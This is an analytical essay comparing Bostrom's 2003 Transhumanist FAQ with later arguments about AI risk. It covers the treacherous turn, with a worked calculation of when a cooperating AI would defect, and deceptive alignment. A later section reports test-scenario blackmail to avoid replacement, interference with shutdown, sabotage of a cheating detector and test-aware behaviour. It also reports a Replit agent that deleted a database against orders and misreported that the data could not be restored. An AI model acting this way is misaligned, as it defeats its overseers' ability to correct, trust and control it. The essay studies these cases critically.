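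Surprisingly, Bostrom attaches no conditions to surveillance in that passage. In 2002 he had listed a permanent surveillance state among the existential disasters, and elsewhere in the FAQ he hopes that the internet will make it harder for dictators to silence dissent. A system that could find one person making a plague at home could also find a dissident printing leaflets. Bostrom examined this problem at length in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he considered whether survival might require near-total surveillance.

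Bostrom's strictest rule is in answer 3.9. Before anyone runs a superintelligence, its builders would have to argue convincingly that launching it is safer than anything else they could do. Bostrom does not say who would judge the argument or enforce the rule.

Engineers in other industries already write safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in particular conditions. Britain introduced them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. A safety case for an AI system might argue that the system cannot cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, or that developers have good evidence it would not try.

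Developers making a safety case normally have to show that the risk is acceptably low, whereas Bostrom asks only whether launching is safer than the alternatives. Suppose a launch carries a 10% risk of extinction. It fails his test if waiting for better safeguards would reduce the total risk to 4%. It passes if a careless rival is about to launch a machine with a 20% risk and launching first would stop the rival. Two competitors could each describe the other as careless, and both could pass. A fixed risk limit of one in a million would stop both, though it would not help if a third developer ignored it.

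Evidence is also harder to get. An oil company can point to decades of experience with similar platforms, but nobody has ever operated a superintelligence. Tests on weaker systems are useful only if the stronger one behaves similarly.

Bostrom's wording also implies a clear moment when someone runs the finished program. Developers of modern AI run their systems repeatedly during training, so a dangerous system could cause harm before anyone decided to release it. To prevent this, the duty would have to apply before or during training.

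### The Proactionary Principle

In *The Proactionary Principle*, Max More argued that the freedom to innovate is so valuable that the burden of proof should fall on anyone who proposes to restrict it. He based the text largely on a summit that the Extropy Institute held in 2004. Its keynote participants included Freitas and Christine Peterson, who had commented on the revised FAQ.

Max More was responding to the precautionary principle. The version he quotes, from the 1999 Wingspread Declaration, supports precautions against a threat of harm even before science has fully established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. More objected that the principle's supporters imagine the worst a new technology could do and assume that stopping it does no harm. He thought that applying the principle widely in the past would have prevented chlorinated water, electricity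 and X-rays.

Bostrom puts the burden of proof on the builders of a superintelligence, as the precautionary principle does, but lets them weigh launching it against the dangers of not launching it, as More would want. His rule covers only machines that might be able to take over the planet, so it is compatible with wide freedom for less dangerous inventions.

More's criteria are difficult to apply to existential risks. He puts known and proven threats before hypothetical ones, and immediate threats before distant ones. No existential disaster has ever happened, so a strict reading would rank all existential risks near the bottom. But he also gives priority to irreversible harm and prefers measures with a high expected value, which would rank even an unlikely extinction near the top. He does not explain which criterion should take precedence.

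Max More circulated a revised version of *The Proactionary Principle* for comment in November 2005. A later text includes a rule that decision-makers should set a trigger for reconsidering a decision once conditions may have changed. This rule would suit a temporary moratorium much better than the permanent relinquishment that More opposed.

### What a week's delay costs

Bostrom makes his own argument against bans and moratoria in answer 3.7. About 150,000 people die every day, so a one-week delay in life extension and the technologies it depends on would cost about a million lives:

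150,000 deaths a day × 7 days = 1,050,000 deaths

The calculation assumes that the technologies would eventually prevent almost all deaths, that everyone would get them at once, and that a week lost in research delays everything afterwards by a week. A short pause could lead to far fewer deaths than calculated, but it would still lead to some if the technologies worked.

In answer 3.4, Bostrom gives a rule that seems to support the opposite conclusion. He argues that because the benefits of technology could be so vast, whether people get them at all matters more than whether they get them in the best possible form. He therefore recommends, as a rule of thumb, acting to "minimize net existential risk". Philosophers often call this rule "maxipok" because it aims to maximise the probability of an OK outcome.

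One way to compare the two answers is to count only people alive in 2003, when the world's population was about 6.3 billion. One percentage point of extinction risk equals 63 million expected deaths, about as many as would occur during a 60-week delay at 1.05 million deaths a week. Someone who cared only about those people should accept a one-year pause if it reduced the risk by one percentage point. A ten-year pause would have to reduce it by almost nine points.

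Bostrom partly avoids the conflict by asking for maximum speed only "in at least some fields". Governments could speed up medicine and slow down weapons research. But he expects the most powerful medicine to come from nanotechnology and superintelligence, which are also among the greatest dangers he identifies.

The comparison changes if future generations count. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argued that a civilisation with very advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy lives across the accessible universe, so every year of delay loses a huge amount of potential value. Even so, he concluded that utilitarians should try to maximise the safety of progress rather than its speed.

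If civilisation could flourish at a steady rate for a billion years, starting ten million years late would lose 1% of the total, whereas extinction would lose all of it. A one-percentage-point reduction in extinction risk would then be worth a delay of up to ten million years, compared with 60 weeks if only people alive in 2003 count. Bostrom considers mainly living people in answer 3.7 and humanity's whole potential in answer 3.4, but he does not tell readers that he has changed what he is measuring.

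### Bostrom's later case for speed

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) returns to the interests of living people. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient with a fatal disease. Refusing the operation isn't safe, because without superintelligence everyone alive today will probably die of aging or something else.

In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left. A successful superintelligence would keep everyone's annual risk of death at about the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability x of killing everyone, a launch increases life expectancy when

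(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%

If success added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 instead of 40, the limit would fall to 33%. Bostrom also gives a general formula that allows life to become better as well as longer:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the annual risks of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. With 60 years of life expectancy and a life twice as good, the limit would be 67%.

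The 97% figure is correct as arithmetic but much less useful as advice. At a 96% risk, each person has a 4% chance of living 1,400 years, which gives an average of 56 years. That is more than 40, but there is a 96% chance that everybody dies almost immediately. Many people would refuse the gamble because they value their next few decades more than a small chance of living for centuries. Bostrom's more complicated models allow for this preference, and for caring less about the distant future.

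People can also wait for safer methods. In the models that include time, the best delay depends on the initial risk and on how quickly safety research reduces it. A short wait is enough when research is very fast, and waiting achieves little when it is very slow, since people keep dying in the meantime. The longest delays come when research moves at a moderate pace, though most are still shorter than ten years. Under many of the models' assumptions, the best course is to move quickly to the necessary capability and then pause briefly before full use. Discounting the future at 3% a year lengthens the waits, because the distant centuries that a successful launch might add count for less.

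Bostrom also describes a 2021 model by Binder that weighs a one-off risk from superintelligence against the background risk people face from other dangers while they wait. Under this model, it is best to wait until the proportional gain in safety is no larger than the background risk. For example, if another year of research would raise the chance of a safe launch from 70% to 71%, the proportional gain is about 1.4%. Waiting is then worthwhile if the background risk for the year is 0.2%, but not if it is 2%.

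The background risk for an individual includes ordinary death, while the risk for humanity as a whole includes only existential disasters. A person of 85 may therefore have good reason to want a quick launch when humanity has good reason to wait. A child could reasonably wait much longer than the average person in Bostrom's model.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not withdraw Bostrom's earlier view. In a note at the start of the online version, he says he had planned a separate analysis aimed at minimising existential risk but set it aside for future work "which might never get done". In the discussion below the paper, a critic expected people to quote it as support for acceleration in general. Someone who appears to be Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the paper's standpoint all things considered, although it might be one part of a more plausible view.

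In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström read Bostrom's paper as an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he found "abhorrent" in present circumstances. That label leaves out the pause Bostrom recommends before full use, but Häggström has a good reason to object to the paper's standpoint. Its models give no weight to people who might live later, although a decision that could end humanity affects them too.

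### Proposals to prohibit superintelligence

Bostrom's paper was partly a reply to Yudkowsky, who had helped edit the FAQ in 2003. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better AI algorithms. Bostrom notes that their treaty would have no time limit, although they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after genetically engineered geniuses have helped make it safe. They still share the transhumanist hope of enhancing people, but want this to happen before superintelligence is built.

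Yudkowsky and Soares think that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. If they are right and a ban would work, the FAQ's rule of minimising existential risk requires one. Bostrom replies that everyone now alive would also die if superintelligence were never built, but this objection applies much more strongly to a permanent ban than to a ten-year one.

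In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. Under the FAQ's approach, developers could proceed once they had made a strong case, but under this proposal they would also have to convince most scientists and much of the public. Meeting that standard would take longer, but it would be harder for a company to do so by judging its own work.

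Opponents of a pause have repeated the replies to Joy, especially the one about violators. In a May 2025 interview, US Vice President JD Vance worried that China might continue AI development if the United States paused. Bostrom says that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. An agreement covering both countries would answer Vance's objection if each could check that the other was complying.

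A ban may be easier to enforce for AI than Joy expected. The most capable systems have required huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and large data centres use so much electricity that they are difficult to hide. In this respect AI has turned out more like nuclear weapons than like the technologies Joy described, which need only knowledge. But better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs, so an agreement that controlled only chips would weaken over time. A ban might therefore also have to cover research into algorithms. Inspectors would then face the problem Joy described, because a few people can work on an algorithm in private and send it anywhere once it is finished.

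## How the FAQ compares with later arguments about AI risk

Bostrom's warnings about AI in the FAQ fill only a few paragraphs. People who now argue that superintelligence could kill everyone, including his former editor Yudkowsky, rely on several ideas that do not appear there. The table compares eight later claims with the 2003 text. A claim is "implied" if Bostrom did not state it but his argument depends on it or it follows easily from what he wrote.

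| Later claim | In the FAQ | Nearest passage |
|---|---|---|
| A very intelligent machine could have almost any goal | Implied | A superintelligence's goals might amount to indifference or hostility to people |
| Most goals give a machine reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown | Absent | Indifference could cause extinction, for reasons Bostrom does not give |
| A machine might behave well until it is strong enough to win | Absent | Builders must make a strong case before launch |
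| Training can produce goals that nobody intended | Absent | The danger comes from "imprudently or maliciously" designed machines |
| A few people could use AI to seize power | Stated | The first superintelligence might serve one person or a small group |
| People could lose control gradually to many ordinary systems | Absent | None |
| AI short of superintelligence could help people make other weapons | Implied | Specialised engineering AI might speed up nanotechnology |
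| Competition could push developers to launch unsafe AI | Absent | Bostrom fears an arms race in nanotechnology |

### Any goal, similar means

Bostrom's worry about an indifferent superintelligence assumes that a machine can be highly intelligent without being good. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) developed this assumption into the orthogonality thesis, which holds that, in principle, an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. He pictured intelligence and goals as perpendicular axes of a graph on which each point is a possible agent.

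Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. This narrow definition let him avoid the question of whether a fully rational being would have to be moral. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, and would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom could accept that, because the man could still plan brilliantly around his preference. Likewise, even if an immoral machine isn't truly rational, it could still be good at achieving its goals, and people would have to deal with what it does.

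The orthogonality thesis is about which machines are possible, not which ones people are likely to build. Bostrom went further when he wrote that a machine that only calculates the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one with human values. Modern language models complicate that claim. They learn from human writing and can discuss human values fluently, so teaching a machine what people value has turned out to be easier than many expected, though a machine that knows what people value may not act on it.

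The FAQ gives no general reason why a superintelligence's indifference to humans would be deadly. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) offered one in *The Basic AI Drives*. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives" and expected them unless designers deliberately counteracted them.

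Bostrom credited Omohundro's work as pioneering and developed it into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate goals help with so many final goals that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. For example, a machine that calculates pi will calculate more digits if it stays switched on and has more computers, so both serve its goal even if it doesn't fear death. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People fill in tax returns without having an urge to, because not doing so would get in the way of almost everything else they want.

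People could be an obstacle to such a machine, and Bostrom adds in a footnote that "they certainly constitute physical resources". This explains how a machine indifferent to people could cause their extinction. The FAQ leaves out this explanation, although Bostrom had already described AIs taking humanity's resources in a 1999 mailing-list message.

The argument is much stronger for a machine with no rivals than for a weak one. Bostrom allows that an agent may find that gathering more resources isn't worth the effort if it lacks technology that makes expansion easy, or if it has competitors as powerful as itself. An agent might also change its own final goals, for example so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. And it would have to weigh any reason to resist shutdown against other reasons, including the likelihood that resistance will fail.

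### A machine that waits

The FAQ has no counterpart to the "treacherous turn" that Bostrom described in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and attacks once it is strong enough to win. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, describes a scenario that begins with years of steady progress. Driverless cars have fewer accidents as their software improves, and military robots kill fewer bystanders. People conclude that smarter machines are safer. Researchers then test a much more general AI in an isolated environment, find that it behaves better with every increase in intelligence, and let it out.

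A simple calculation shows why the good results might mean little. Suppose an AI expects to achieve 10% of what it wants by cooperating, all of it by taking over, and nothing if it tries to take over and fails. If p is its chance of success, taking over is the better choice when

p × 100% > 10%, or p > 10%

The AI cooperates when its chance of success is 2% and attacks when it is 60%. Its goals are the same in both cases, so a perfect record of cooperation at 2% is no evidence about how it will behave at 60%. With the same figures, an AI that could achieve 90% of what it wants by cooperating would wait to attack until its chance of success passed 90%.

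Bostrom thought deception could also take less obvious forms. An AI might not mind being destroyed if it expected its programmers to replace it with another machine that had a similar goal. It might even malfunction in a way that misled the engineers into trusting its successor too much. In another of his examples, an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy does good work at first. Then it becomes clever enough to realise that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would make the sponsor happy more reliably.

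The treacherous turn is a problem for the FAQ's rule that builders must make a strong case before launching a superintelligence. Most of their evidence would come from tests, and a machine that understood the tests could pass them even if it was unsafe. However, to deceive people successfully from the start, a machine would need to develop long-term goals, an accurate picture of its situation and considerable skill before anyone noticed any of them. If AI improves gradually, some systems will probably try to deceive people and do it badly, which would warn developers.

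### Goals that nobody chose

In the FAQ, Bostrom refers to an imprudently or maliciously designed superintelligence, which puts the fault in the design. In modern machine learning, developers choose a score and a training method instead of writing a goal into the system directly. The method then adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the system until it scores well.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls the score used in training the base objective. If training produces a system that itself searches for good plans, the paper calls that system a mesa-optimizer and whatever it uses to rank its plans its mesa-objective. The two objectives need to agree only in the situations that come up during training, so they could differ in others.

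They give the example of an agent that learns to find its way through mazes where every door is red. It might learn either of two objectives:

O_base = 1 for reaching a door, otherwise 0

O_alt = 1 for reaching something red, otherwise 0

The two objectives give identical scores throughout training, so more practice in those mazes cannot distinguish them. In a new maze where the doors are blue and some other objects are red, an agent with O_alt will skilfully go to the wrong place.

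Evolution offers a rough comparison. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it produced people who want food, sex and company, and many of them use contraception. Hubinger and colleagues call this analogy evocative but do not expect it to survive close scrutiny.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" divides the problem of giving AI good goals into two parts. Outer alignment means choosing a base objective that matches what the programmers want. Inner alignment means making sure the trained system's own objective matches the base objective. For example, an agent trained to reach doors that are always red might learn to look for red objects instead, even if reaching doors is what the programmers want. Bostrom's calculating machine and paperclip maker mainly illustrate the outer problem, since each machine faithfully pursues the wrong goal that people gave it.

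The inner problem is also one way a treacherous turn could begin. An AI with the wrong objective might learn enough about its training to give the answers its developers reward, which would keep them from changing its objective, and then pursue that objective later. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment.

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated a simpler version of the problem. They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end, still avoiding obstacles. This supports the warning that a system can keep its skills in a new situation but pursue the wrong goal. The experiment does not show that the agent was searching through plans. Hubinger and colleagues themselves wrote that the conditions that produce such systems were "very poorly understood".

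The FAQ comes closest to this problem when Bostrom considers a machine that learns like an infant, but he draws no conclusion about its goals.

### Power for a few people, or for nobody

The FAQ needs little correction on seizure of power, since Bostrom already considered a superintelligence serving only a few people to be an existential risk.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a person or small group could use AI to seize power. Leaders usually need the help of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems could replace these people and obey one leader. Someone could also build secret loyalties into systems that appeared to serve everybody, or a few people could keep the most powerful systems for themselves and use them to plan a coup. The paper recommends rules against AI that helps with coups, checks for hidden loyalties,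 and giving more than one group access to powerful systems.

None of this requires a superintelligence as the FAQ defines it. An army of obedient machines with ordinary soldiers' skills might be enough. Bostrom's scenario depends on one machine's superior planning and new technologies, so a reader who thought such a machine unlikely might also dismiss this danger, which could arrive earlier.

In another 2025 paper, on "gradual disempowerment", Jan Kulveit and colleagues described how people could gradually lose power without anyone planning a coup. Governments now need citizens' work, taxes and military service, and companies need workers and customers. If AI replaces people in these roles, institutions will have less reason to look after them, and people will be less able to object. Joy had described something similar in the article Bostrom replied to, but Bostrom's reply is about bans and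 does not discuss it.

### When does the danger begin?

Bostrom claimed that the AI systems of 2003 and their "near-term successors" did not threaten human existence, and that a serious risk would emerge only when AI capabilities "approach or surpass those of humans".

The FAQ's claim about near-term AI was correct on any ordinary reading, but it was also easy to get right. The AI of 2003 could play chess and filter spam, and the main advances of the following decade were in tasks such as recognising speech and pictures. The claim doesn't cover systems built more than twenty years later, so they can't disprove it, and it gives no reason to think they are safe.

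The claim about human-level capabilities is harder to test because AI has approached human ability unevenly, so there is no single date on which it came close to humans in general. In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. A month earlier, Anthropic had reported a trial in which its Claude model ran a small office shop and lost money, partly by selling metal cubes for less than they cost.

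The answer also depends on what counts as a "serious risk". AI far below human ability has already done serious harm. The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm in its checks on childcare benefits, and officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Many fell into debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. In the FAQ's terms, this disaster was endurable because it ruined lives but did not threaten humanity's future.

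Bostrom probably meant existential risk, since that is the main subject of the answer. If so, nobody has refuted him, but the absence of a catastrophe is weak support because a risk can be real for many years before anything happens, as with nuclear war. Weaker AI might also contribute to an existential disaster that it could not cause alone. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* argued this in 2022, citing AI's effects on relations between states, cybersecurity and the spread of information. Bostrom had already mentioned AI for engineering that could help people design nanotechnology.

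### Blackmail, shutdown and cheating

In experiments in 2025, systems well short of superintelligence showed some of the behaviour that Omohundro and Bostrom had predicted. Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies in simulated workplaces. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces a summary of the results, in which models from every major provider showed at least some willingness to use blackmail, corporate espionage or other harmful methods to reach their goals.

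In the best-known scenario, a model managed a fictional company's email and had an ordinary business goal. The emails revealed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a more extreme scenario, most of the models cancelled an emergency alert that would have saved the executive's life in at least some runs.

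The researchers deliberately left the models few harmless ways to avoid replacement and showed them the compromising information, so these percentages do not measure how often models behave this way in real use. As of June 2025, Anthropic knew of no similar case outside testing. Models have also read many stories in which computers resist shutdown, and may have been imitating them. Even so, a model could behave the same way at a company whose real emails resembled the test scenario.

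Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real, but in 6.5% of the runs where it said it was in a test. The two sets of runs may have differed in other ways, so this does not prove that believing the situation was real caused the difference. If it did, tests that models recognise will make them look safer than they are.

In its summary, Anthropic attributes the behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning". Bostrom had warned in 2012 against assuming that machines have human passions, which is easy to assume of an office assistant that resorts to blackmail. The experiment shows what the models wrote and did, but not that any of them feared replacement, and the instrumental convergence thesis doesn't require that they did.

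Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested more directly how models respond to shutdown. It gave them simple mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down if they continued. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When told to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. When they told the models plainly that shutdown took priority over the task, the interference stopped. Palisade later reported that some models still resisted shutdown when given other clear instructions. The cause matters because confusion and self-preservation need different remedies, but an AI that keeps working through a shutdown to finish its task would also be behaving as Omohundro predicted.

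The evidence closest to Hubinger's concern came from Anthropic in November 2025. Researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real training exercises where cheating earned a high score. As expected, it learned to cheat, but it also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help write a program to detect such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those exercises largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, though the model still cheated.

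The FAQ's warning about "imprudent" design might apply to this model, but only if imprudence includes using an exercise with a loophole that the developers missed. The warning about malicious design does not apply, because no one had given the model a malicious goal.

Training can also reduce such behaviour. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI for deception, reported that they had trained o3 to follow rules against secretly breaking instructions or withholding information. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, so some of the improvement may have occurred because it recognised that it was being tested.

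Outside the laboratory, in July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live business database after its user, the investor Jason Lemkin, had told it not to make changes. It also told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. In November, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and a few of the attacks succeeded. Claude also claimed to have found passwords, but they did not work.

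The Replit agent disobeyed its user, while Claude largely did what the hackers asked, so better obedience would have prevented only the first incident. Both incidents did real damage, but neither came close to threatening human existence. The experiments are a stronger reason to worry about extinction, because they produced on a small scale the behaviour that would be most dangerous in a much more capable system. They also give some reason for hope, since the attempts at deception were often clumsy enough for people to catch.

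### Turing and Wiener

Some of the later arguments about AI risk are much older than the FAQ. In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing warned about machines taking control and suggested that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". In a radio talk the same year, he considered turning off the power at strategic moments, but thought that people should feel greatly humbled even if this worked. He did not say what goals the machines would have or why losing control to them might be fatal.

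Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, came closer to the modern argument in a 1960 article in *Science*. He warned that if people use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with, they had "better be quite sure" that its purpose is the one they really want. In his 1964 book *God & Golem, Inc.*, he used the story of the monkey's paw, in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death. As in Bostrom's example of the calculating machine, someone gets exactly what they asked for but loses something they valued far more.

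Arthur Samuel, who had written a program that learned to play draughts, raised an early version of a common objection to Wiener's article. He replied in *Science* that machines have no will and can only carry out the intentions of the people who program them. This reply is not enough, because the agent that ran past the coin had no will of its own in any dramatic sense and still did something its programmers had not intended.

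It is unclear how much Turing or Wiener influenced the FAQ. Good and Vinge are documented sources for its ideas, but the only evidence for Turing and Wiener is that their ideas are similar. Bostrom's 2005 history of transhumanism discusses Turing only for his test of whether a computer can pass for a human in conversation. Wiener's warning also reached recent AI research separately from the FAQ. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the leading university textbook on AI, quotes it in his argument that machines should remain uncertain about what people want.

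### What Bostrom and Yudkowsky carried forward

The link between the FAQ and the later case is easiest to document through Bostrom and Yudkowsky. In 2005 Bostrom wrote that it could be regarded as a "crime against humanity" to create a superintelligent machine without a thorough risk analysis and adequate safety features. This restates, in harsher words, the FAQ's duty to justify a launch. In the same text, he reports Yudkowsky's argument that simple rules, such as Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, would have deadly unintended consequences.

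Bostrom then co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), to which Yudkowsky contributed a chapter on AI. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom quotes Yudkowsky's joke about old science fiction magazine covers that showed a monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress, as if a giant insect would find her attractive. He also cites a 1997 work by Chislenko, whom he remembered as a regular on the Extropians list, in a passage on software agents that swap memories and skills. Some of the later theory therefore came from the same circle as the FAQ, whether or not any of them consulted it.

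The clearest successor is a set of questions and answers that Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risks FAQ*, wrote for a general audience.

| Subject | 2003 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk | At least 20% before people can become posthuman | Estimates of 10–20% this century are "fairly typical" |
| Stopping technology | A worldwide ban is unrealistic, would cost great benefits and might increase the danger | Halting progress would probably fail, and success would itself be an existential catastrophe if permanent |
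| People in need now | "We should do both" | Doing both may be the correct answer, but the moral questions are unsettled |
| How to help most | Join the transhumanist project | Support research on existential risk |
| AI | The dangers of bad goals, and friendliness as the remedy | Superintelligence appears in a list of risks, with a mention of Yudkowsky's institute |

In 2003 Bostrom argued that transhumanism might be the most efficient way to improve the world because the stakes were enormous and few people were working on it. In 2013 he made almost the same case for existential risk research and did not mention transhumanism. He also dropped the argument that poor people may tolerate more risk.

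The 2013 FAQ contains less about AI than the 2003 version. By then, Bostrom had moved his detailed argument for AI safety into papers and was about to publish it as a book.

He also added a calculation of what is at stake. If a billion people could live on Earth at a time for another billion years, and each lived for about a century, the future would contain 10¹⁶ lives. He concluded that reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least ten times a billion lives. The correct figure is 100 times smaller:

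10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸, or 100 million lives

The mistake hardly affects the argument, since 100 million lives would still be a huge gain from so small a change. But it does show how easily errors in such large numbers go unnoticed. The result also depends on giving possible future people as much weight as living ones, which Bostrom acknowledges is disputed.

Bostrom was still recommending differential technological development in 2015. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom* (2015), he thought faster progress in nanotechnology would probably increase existential risk, partly because it could produce better computers and so bring powerful AI sooner. He had not given this reason in the FAQ, where he argued only that superintelligence could make nanotechnology safer.

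He also told Open Philanthropy that adding 100 talented people to AI safety and 100 to AI development would reduce the risk overall, even if faster AI development was harmful in itself. If 50 people worked on safety and 10,000 on development, for example, this would triple the number of safety researchers and increase the number of developers by 1%. He was also less confident than he had been in the FAQ that faster progress in surveillance would help.

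Bostrom's 2014 book had much more visible influence than the FAQ. Elon Musk recommended it publicly, and in 2015 he gave $10 million for research on keeping AI safe, of which $1.5 million went towards a centre that Bostrom led. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in human-level AI, helping DeepMind find funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky had hoped to make AI safe, so this was not the result he wanted.

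### The charge of a bad inheritance

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres consider this history a reason to distrust the whole project. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they argue that the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do almost any intellectual task, grew out of seven related ideologies. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

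They trace these ideologies to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, and argue that its racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread among people trying to build AGI. In their view, this leads to AI that harms marginalised groups and concentrates power, while developers use talk of safety and benefits to humanity to escape accountability. They also argue on engineering grounds that nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, so they want researchers to build systems with specific, defined tasks that people can test.

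Transhumanism does have some historical links to eugenics. Julian Huxley, whom Bostrom credits with what appears to be the first use of the word "transhumanism", was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. In his history of transhumanism, Bostrom introduces Huxley as a biologist, the first head of UNESCO and a founder of the World Wildlife Fund, but does not mention that presidency. Critics also point to a racist email that Bostrom sent to the Extropians list in the 1990s, for which he apologised in 2023.

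In the FAQ's answer on eugenics, Bostrom rejects state control of reproduction except in extreme cases, such as a genetic change that would clearly harm the child. He defends public funding for genetic counselling and therapies that would lead to fewer disabled children, and acknowledges that some disability activists would call this eugenic. His history describes the forced sterilisation of about 64,000 people in the United States and says that transhumanists condemn such programmes. The difference between coercion and choice matters, but it does not fully answer Gebru and Torres, who also object to the belief that some kinds of human life are better than others.

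Even if this account of the ancestry is right, it does not settle whether a superintelligence with bad goals would be dangerous. People with terrible motives can make sound arguments. The instrumental convergence thesis depends on whether resources and survival help with most goals, and the coin experiment would have had the same result whatever its designers thought about eugenics.

An argument's origins do matter when it relies on judgment. Bostrom offered no calculation for his 20% estimate, so readers have to decide how far to trust him and the people who shaped his views. A small group of similar people may also overlook dangers that would be obvious to others. Gebru and Torres make a strong argument that talk of distant catastrophes can draw attention away from people AI is already harming.

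Turing and Wiener are the best evidence that the worry about AI does not depend on the transhumanist movement, because they wrote decades before it existed in its modern form. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are weaker evidence. Both spent most of their careers on neural networks and said in 2023 that recent progress had changed their minds about the danger, but Bostrom's arguments were widely known by then, so they may not have reached their views independently.

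The account of why companies are building AGI is also incomplete. Altman's remarks support it, but profit and competition between states would be strong motives even without transhumanists. The idea of a single bundle also doesn't easily explain why its members disagree so sharply, since some want to build superintelligence as fast as possible and Yudkowsky wants governments to ban it. Gebru and Torres also think nobody should be trying to build such a machine, though their main reason is that nobody could adequately test it. On that question, Yudkowsky is closer to them than to the companies he helped inspire.
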